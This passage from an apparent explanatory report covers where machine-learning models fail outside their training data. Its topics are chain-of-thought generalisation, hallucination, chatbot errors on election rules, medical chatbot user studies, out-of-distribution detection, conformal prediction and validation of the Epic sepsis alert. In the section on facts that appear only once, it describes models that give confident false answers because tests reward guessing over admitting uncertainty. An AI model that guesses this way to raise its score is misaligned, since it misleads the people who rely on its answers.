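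A similar experiment from November 2026 had much better results. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small existing language model, on short sequences of operations such as reversing a string or removing repeated symbols. They then tested it on longer sequences. In most versions of the experiment, the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operations after each step.

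| Training tasks | Writes out steps? | Correct on 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | yes | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three steps | yes | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three and five steps | yes | 100% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Three steps | no | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The model also handled sequences that included an operation it had practised only by itself, getting 67% to 87% of nine-step tasks right, depending on the operation. When the researchers removed the full record of the string and the remaining operations, which helped the model keep track of the task, accuracy on seven-step tasks dropped from 85% to 68%.

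Their explanation is that a long task needs no new knowledge if every step in it is familiar. The chance of an error somewhere in the task is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step, and Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. Breaking a problem into parts is also what lets a causal model replace a billion combinations of facts with 240 probabilities. But it can't supply a step that the language model has never learned.

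The transfer was also imperfect. The model trained on three-step tasks would have scored 98% on nine-step tasks (0.993 cubed) if each step had remained as reliable, but it scored 79%. Both experiments use toy problems and models far smaller than the best ones of late 2026. For large systems that can search and check their work, the mathematical proofs are much better evidence.

### Facts that appear only once

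A language model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, as it can a proof, so it has to guess unless it has the date from some source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this to explain why models make plausible false statements. They asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

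Their theorem covers base models, which are language models after the first stage of training, before developers turn them into assistants. It applies to facts with no pattern behind them. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements, and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ concerns the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. It is the difference between how often the model produces those answers and how often they occur in the training text, and it is zero for a model that is calibrated in this sense.

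Suppose the training text states 100 million birthdays, all correctly, and 20 million of them appear only once. Then s is 20%, 2/E is about 0.5% and the next term is about 1.5%. Subtracting the last two from s leaves 18%, so a calibrated base model will give a false birthday at least 18% of the time when asked the same mix of questions.

Good–Turing estimation uses the share of facts that appear once to estimate the chance that the next question concerns a person whose birthday the model has never seen. If the training text usually answers such questions with a date, a model that imitates the text will also give a date, which will nearly always be wrong. More text won't necessarily help, because it also brings in new people.

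Kalai and colleagues stress that this makes false statements inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others would make no false statements. Further training can make a language model behave more like that program, and a search tool can supply facts the model lacks.

They argue that false statements survive this further training because of the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, compared with 0 for saying "I don't know". Answering would improve its expected score only if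 it were more than 90% sure. A hospital could set its own penalty according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Voting rules that change

Some facts are easy to find but go out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines and polling places in the United States differ between states, counties and precincts and change with each election. Even a model trained on every past rule would need the current rules to answer questions about them correctly.

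Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. NPR covered the results in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

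On voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the test through its developer interface, but the nonprofit said its own comparison with the web version gave similar results (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). All these companies train on enormous amounts of text, so the amount probably doesn't explain such large differences. How each product finds and uses current information is a more likely cause.

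Looking things up doesn't fully close the gaps, though. Across the whole project, the answers contained about ten citations each, and many of the answers were still wrong. The chatbots also gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other tests had mixed results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, close to the October figure, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. CyberScoop reported follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which two models' error rates had fallen to zero. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, so they could leave out the candidate a voter wanted even when every name listed was correct.

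This kind of gap is fairly easy to repair, because somebody publishes the correct answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership with Democracy Works, which supplies polling places and other voting details for ChatGPT to display. ChatGPT can then rely much less on what the model learned in training, but somebody still has to keep the supplier's data current.

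### What people leave out of their questions

No public source could show whether the woman's headache came on suddenly. She has to tell the chatbot herself, and she may not realise that this detail matters.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

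| Who named the conditions | Responses with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model alone, given the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people who didn't use a language model as for people who did. All the groups chose the right level of care in roughly 43% of responses. The models alone were right in 56.3%, so their medical judgement was also far from perfect.

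Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant described only part of the problem in the first message, and added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not good at picking out the correct ones. In the most alarming case, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

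Tests without real people would have missed most of this. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, yet participants sometimes scored below 20% on scenarios where the model scored above 80% on the exam questions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results only weakly predicted where participants would fail.

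The study has two important limits. It tested models from 2024, and a newer chatbot may ask better questions, something a hospital form can't do. The participants were also acting out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a paragraph can include, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well.

Doctors have this problem too. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) accepts that the best models now match or beat doctors on demanding diagnostic problems, but argues against letting them decide alone how urgent a new patient is. It says, "The deficit is not knowledge." *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026)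 cautions that the way researchers set up a test also affects how often a model appears to fail. Exam scores therefore can't show how well a chatbot will help a real person, and a bad result in an artificial test may be misleading too.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

The contrast between mathematics and triage may be part of a wider divide. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They base this partly on their own tests, in which AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected.

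Other results support the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take people. On its original set of tasks, that length doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an update that METR published in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

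A developer can reward a model for a proof that passes a proof checker, but has no such checker for a research question that turns out to matter five years later. Experts can grade the work instead, but that brings back the weaknesses of expert labels. Most decisions in a hospital or a bank also lack a checker, because their outcomes come late or never.

One argument against a widening divide is that a rejected paper shows only that a gap exists today. Naam (2026) does give figures over time in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than projections from benchmark scores implied. The projected length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure. But this compares real work with an extrapolation, and as the models improve, employees may give them harder tasks,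 which would hide some of the progress.

Methods other than automatic checking may also work for open-ended tasks. Language models can already extract useful guidance from records of expert tutoring, even though no formula defines a good reply to a child. AI also contributes to at least one kind of open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

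Narayanan concedes in a separate post that AI agents could overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgement in the near future. Even then, he expects people to keep a role, because they can give an AI any task they can specify well enough but will still have to do the work between tasks that nobody has been able to specify. For the woman with the headache, that work includes noticing that she hasn't said how the pain began.

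## Detecting single cases that differ from the training data

A model with gaps in its training data could still be safe to use if it came with a reliable way to spot the cases that fall into those gaps. The two-year-old with a fever would then get a nurse instead of a score. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, and most versions of it work as follows:

1. The model processes the case as usual.
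2. A separate formula, the detector, turns the model's internal numbers into one score for how familiar the case looks.
3. The program compares the score with a threshold. Researchers often set it so that 95% of familiar cases pass.
4. If the case passes, the model answers. If it fails, the model abstains or passes the case to a person.

### Three familiarity scores

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

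p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The largest p_k serves as the familiarity score. Suppose a classifier knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and produces these invented raw scores.

| Picture | Aeroplane | Cat | Truck | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 1 | 5 | 0 | 98% |
| Blurred photo of a cat | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 51% |
| Photo of a dog | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 94% |

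For the clear photo, e¹, e⁵ and e⁰ are about 2.7, 148.4 and 1. Their sum is 152.1, and 148.4/152.1 is 98%, so the clear photo passes a threshold of 80%. The blurred cat fails, although the classifier was trained on cats, and the dog passes as a cat.

The energy score uses the same raw scores but keeps their overall size:

energy score = ln Σ_j e^(z_j)

Researchers usually put a minus sign in front of the energy score and call the result the energy. The blurred cat's energy score is 2.7. Adding 10 to each of its raw scores would leave the probabilities unchanged but raise the energy score to 12.7. This sensitivity to the size of the raw scores can help detect unfamiliar cases if familiar ones tend to produce larger raw scores.

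The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's features, which are the numbers in the network's last layer before the raw scores. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new case with features h, the squared distance to class c is:

d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The detector measures a case's distance to the nearest class, and a large distance means the case is unfamiliar. If the features vary independently, the formula expresses the difference on each feature in standard deviations, squares it, and adds up the results. A difference of 3 units therefore adds 1 to the total for a feature whose standard deviation is 3, and 36 for a feature whose standard deviation is 0.5.

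### Aeroplanes, cats, trucks and a dog

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these scores measures whether a case is new. Those based on class probabilities or raw scores measure how sure the model is about which of its labels applies, and the Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual.

Researchers trained a small image network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A network can learn to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

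A network can be unsure about familiar cases and confident about new ones. Networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, are often unsure about a familiar photograph that shows several objects, because several labels are correct. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The networks were also as confident about striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of the new ones on average.

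To test whether a better formula would fix this, Li and colleagues built an oracle, a simple classifier trained on the features of both familiar and new pictures. Real detectors can't be trained this way because nobody has examples of the new cases beforehand. On a difficult set of new pictures, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect, even though its features came from the largest network in the study, which was trained on internet-scale data. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, but that may be too strong, because the oracle was a linear classifier and a more flexible one might detect differences that it missed.

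Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they gave weight to features unrelated to how the new pictures differed from the training data. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of new picture did worse on other kinds, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which kind will appear.

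The study also tested the usual remedies. Larger networks with broader training did better, but improved very slowly on the hard cases. Ensembles use disagreement between several copies of a model as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. But as the training data grow, the copies' predictions become more similar, even for inputs unlike any in the data. For example, five copies of a weather model all predicted that a severe hurricane would stay moderate. In a test of a related method, detection got worse as the researchers added familiar training data.

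Training a network to give low-confidence predictions for a collection of outliers improved its detection of unfamiliar cases on most test sets, but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of things it was supposed to recognise. Another network was trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines.

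Developers often fit a detector on half of an outlier collection and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that a detector can score well on this test by recognising that particular collection. When they tested on a collection that had not been used for fitting, the AUROC of one heavily fitted detector fell from 0.989 to 0.917 for ImageNet networks. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A score that used no outliers reached 0.808 there, so fitting on outliers had made detection worse. Using a separate outlier collection only to choose a single setting did not make detection worse.

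### When detection works

In theory, a method can detect cases that differ from the training data if certain assumptions hold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to do this from familiar cases alone, but notes that the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which assumptions are enough. Assuming that new and familiar cases never overlap is not enough, because too many different boundaries between them would fit any finite set of records.

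A detector can learn to distinguish new cases from familiar ones if every new case lies more than a known distance τ from all possible familiar ones. It accepts a case only if it lies within τ of a recorded familiar case, so it never accepts a new one. It rejects many familiar cases at the start, but these false alarms become rare as the records accumulate.

Whether this helps a hospital depends on what the distance measures. If the patient's form records age, a two-year-old is far from every adult. But a detector that uses only the form can't tell apart two men with identical records, even if one of them is grey and sweating.

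Benchmark results in 2026 range from excellent to poor. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet network, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

| New pictures | Share that the best detector let through |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Mislabelled pictures from ImageNet itself | 65.0% |

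The last row covers 655 pictures of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that its makers had mistakenly labelled with one. For example, they labelled a Denison barb (a fish) as an electric ray. Each figure comes from the detector that did best on that set, so a developer who has to choose a detector in advance should expect worse results.

The choice of detector matters a lot. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the ranking of detectors depends on the trained network and on how different the new cases are. For one network in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.82 on very different pictures, while the energy score had 0.53.

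Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match pictures to words. These models can compare a picture with a list of names for things outside the known classes. The best of them let through 51% of the mislabelled pictures when a language model suggested the names, and 6% when the list had the correct names. So the model's features captured the difference, but using them well required knowing the correct names in advance.

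Detectors are most useful for gross mismatches, such as a knee X-ray that someone sends to a chest model by mistake. The check costs almost nothing, and catching 99% of such errors is well worth having. Subtler cases are harder, and rarity makes them harder still. Suppose the imaginary hospital sees 500 patients a day, six of them of a new type. A threshold that passes 95% of familiar patients will flag about 25 of them a day. If the new patients stand out as clearly as plants do, the detector catches nearly all six, and about one flag in five is correct. If they are as hard to spot as the mislabelled pictures, it catches two, and about one flag in thirteen is correct. (Comparing a whole month's patients with the training records can reveal differences too slight to see in one patient.)

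### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of answers instead of one. The set contains the correct answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) explains the method and extends it to inputs that are distributed differently from the training data.

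Suppose a triage model chooses between "immediate", "urgent" and "can wait". The developer needs some calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training. With 1,000 of them and a 90% target, the steps are:

1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A model that gave it 95% gets an error score of 0.05.
2. Sort the 1,000 error scores and take the 901st smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
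3. For a new patient, keep every answer whose error score would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives 70% to "immediate", 20% to "urgent" and 10% to "can wait", the set contains "immediate" and "urgent".

The proof starts by ranking the new patient's error score for the correct answer together with the 1,000 others. If the new patient is drawn from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001 (ignoring ties). The set contains the correct answer whenever the rank is 901 or lower, which has a probability of 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Using the 900th score would give 89.9%, just short of the target. The proof holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces larger sets.

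The proof does require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Distribution shift violates this requirement. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 93% of patients under 65 and 78% of older patients. In a hospital where 80% of patients are under 65, the overall rate is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 78% = 90%, as guaranteed. In a retirement town where only 30% are under 65, it is 82.5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if the calibration data contain too many cases from a group with small error scores, the cut-off is too low.

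Tibshirani and colleagues measured a drop of the same size in data on noise from aircraft wing sections. The predicted ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time without a shift, and 82.2% of the time after the researchers resampled the test cases to create one.

To correct for this, they weight each calibration case by how common its type is in the new place relative to the calibration data. In the retirement town, each older patient counts 70/20 = 3.5 times and each younger one 30/80 = 0.375 times. The cut-off is then the error score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new patient. In the wing data, this weighting brought the rate back to 90.8%.

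The reweighted version has to know three things:

- It needs the correct weights. A developer can estimate them without any outcomes from the new place, by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. In the wing data, estimated weights gave a rate of 91.0%, but those data had only five input variables.
- The relation between inputs and outcomes must be unchanged, so reweighting can't help with concept shift.
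- The calibration data must cover every type of case in the new place, a condition that *KMM-CP* (2026) also states.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 calibration cases provide only as much information for the retirement town as about 390 equally weighted cases would. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) also points out that the 90% is an average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. An unlucky set can therefore give a lower rate.

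An unfamiliar case can still get a small set. With a cut-off of 15%, the photo of the dog gets a set containing only "cat". "Dog" isn't one of the classes, so the set can't contain the correct answer.

### Comparing repeated answers

A language model writes free text, so there is no short list of classes to score. A popular check is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. Semantic entropy puts a number on this. Another program groups the answers, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. With p_k as the share of answers in group k, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as:

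H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The first and last answers mean the same thing, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and H is 1.04. If all four answers had meant Toronto, H would be 0 and the check would have missed the error, since the capital is Ottawa.

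A model often gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some data sets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites earlier work in which semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88 but consistent ones with 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. It also cites a test on hard science questions in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. The paper itself found that writing out reasoning makes errors more consistent, which suggests that checking for consistency may work less well on newer models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more prone to clinician-confirmed mistakes.

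*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 checks on 17 data sets. On question answering, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own wording and needs only one answer, did better at 0.67 to 0.76. One check that learned from the models' internal numbers reached 0.74 to 0.81, but it was trained and tested on parts of the same data sets, so Lee and Kang's objection may apply to it too. The four main models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results could differ for the best models of late 2026.

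Repetition also can't reveal a fact that the user left out, such as how suddenly a headache came on.

### How often to abstain

Every confidence threshold is a tradeoff between the model's errors and the amount of work left for people. Suppose the triage model handles 1,000 patients, and the hospital sends a patient to a nurse whenever the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold.

| Confidence needed to answer | Model answers | Wrong answers | Patients for the nurse |
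|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 108 (10.8%) | 0 |
| 60% | 920 | 68 (7.4%) | 80 |
| 80% | 800 | 32 (4.0%) | 200 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 (2.0%) | 400 |

The first 80 referrals prevent 40 wrong answers, or one for every two referrals. Going from 80% to 95% takes 200 more referrals and prevents 20 more wrong answers, or one for every ten. The hospital should stop at 80% if a wrong answer is as bad as five referrals, but 95% is better if it is as bad as twenty.

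This assumes that the nurse is always right. If she misjudges one in ten of the patients between 80% and 95%, she does no better with them than the model, so the extra 200 referrals have no benefit.

The table also applies only to patients like those the hospital used to calculate it. Suppose a new disease brings in 30 more patients whose readings look ordinary. The model is over 95% confident about all of them and wrong about 15. Even at the strictest threshold, it now makes 27 mistakes in 630 answers, or 4.3% instead of 2%. If the hospital raised the threshold further, most of the additional patients sent to the nurse would be ones the model had judged correctly.

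## Testing and monitoring a model in a new place

To find out how accurate a model is on its own wards, a hospital has to run it on its patients and compare the scores with what happened to them, because checks on single cases can't measure accuracy. The results can be very different from the developer's, as they were for the Epic sepsis alert. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls this alert perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

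In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. The alert comes from Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of hospital record software. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the program uses each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022.

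### Version 1 outside the developer's test sites

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three independent studies with 922,754 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

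One suspected cause is that the model relied on what doctors already believed. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert about sepsis she already suspects. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan by excluding scores generated after certain events.

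| Scores that count | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. In the last row, which covers the patients a doctor most needs help with, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop could instead be because a patient's record contains fewer test results early in the stay. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported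 benefits for patients.

Epic also defined sepsis differently from the researchers who tested its model at Michigan in 2021. Epic's definition relied on treatment and care, while the researchers used criteria from the CDC and Medicare, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong and attributed the disagreement to how each side defined the onset and timing of sepsis (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

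The mix of patients mattered too. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which version 1 did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Very ill patients may show the signs of sepsis without having it.

The choice of time window can change how well a model appears to perform. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. When the study counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, version 1 of the model caught 14.7% of cases and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. When it counted the whole hospital stay, those figures rose to about 42% and 31%. The longer window makes the model look better but is a poor measure of whether it gives useful warning. Half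 the alerts for septic patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Version 2 and the arithmetic of alarms

Version 2 is a new model built from many small decision trees. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 research definition, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Hospitals can tune it to their own past records. Epic says 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

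*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. For each system, the researchers found the cutoff score that identified 60% of the septic patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that caught 60% | Specificity | Encounters with sepsis | Flagged encounters that were sepsis |
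|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 1.8% | 20% |

Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm stays silent. The last column is the positive predictive value, which depends on the sensitivity s (the share of septic patients caught), the specificity c and the base rate p, the share of patients who have sepsis:

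positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Among 10,000 patients at Michigan, with a base rate of 4.1%, 410 would have sepsis and the alarm would catch 246 of them. It would also go off for 17% of the other 9,590, producing about 1,630 false alarms. About 246 of 1,876 alarms would then be correct, a positive predictive value of 13%. If 1.8% of the patients had sepsis, the same alarm would catch 108 and produce about 1,670 false alarms, lowering the positive predictive value to 6%.

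A buyer who adjusted Michigan's results only for MetroHealth's base rate of 1.8% would have expected 6% of flagged encounters there to be sepsis, but 20% were. The model's specificity at MetroHealth was 96%, which reduced false alarms to about 400 per 10,000 patients. Wong and colleagues suspect that MetroHealth's cases were easier, because more of the patients already had sepsis when they came in and fewer developed it during a long and complicated stay. Oregon's alarms were correct more often than MetroHealth's despite its lower AUROC, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

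### What local tuning repaired

Version 2 ranks patients better than version 1. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged were sepsis. Version 2 also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found a bigger drop in another hospital group, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores recorded before the first lactate order.

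It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from tuning, because all four systems had tuned the model and none tested it untuned. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy in three hospitals around Boston. It caught 62% of cases with an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Those figures are within the range of the tuned sites, which suggests that the new design accounts for much of the gain. The comparison is rough because the patients and the scoring method differed.

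Even after tuning, one hospital's threshold didn't suit the other. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and with Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had many more false alarms. Tuning also couldn't make up for missing test results. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, those patients were 30% of all septic patients, so catching 60% of the rest meant catching about 42% of the total.

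The number of false alarms also remained high. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues show how a per-patient score can hide this burden. It takes each patient's highest score, so a patient who sets off ten false alarms counts as one mistake. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and have less time to set off an alarm. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, a common way to spare the staff, could silence a correct alarm that followed a false one, and it lowered the AUROC to 0.53.

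Small hospitals may not be able to tune the model. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need three and a half years to collect that many, and by then some of the records would describe outdated care.

### A silent trial

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before anyone acts on it. A silent trial of a sepsis model could go like this:

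1. The hospital connects the model to live records and stores its scores without showing them to staff.
2. Before looking at any results, the hospital decides what counts as sepsis and how early a warning has to be to count.
3. When the outcomes are known, analysts compare them with the scores from before treatment began.
4. The hospital chooses a threshold based on how many alarms its staff can handle, then checks the threshold on later patients.

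Dutta and colleagues did this with a locally trained version 2 in 198,494 encounters. Running the model silently matters because an alert can change the label it is later judged by. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a borderline patient can be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because their hospitals relied on the alerts and couldn't turn them off, but the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after version 2 arrived. Their study didn't measure whether the alert saved lives.

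### Comparing new patients with old ones

A silent trial describes the patients of one period. Afterwards the hospital needs to know whether its patients are changing, preferably before the outcomes arrive. The simplest way is to compare the model's inputs, one at a time:

1. Keep a reference sample of patients from the trial.
2. Each month, take a sample of new patients.
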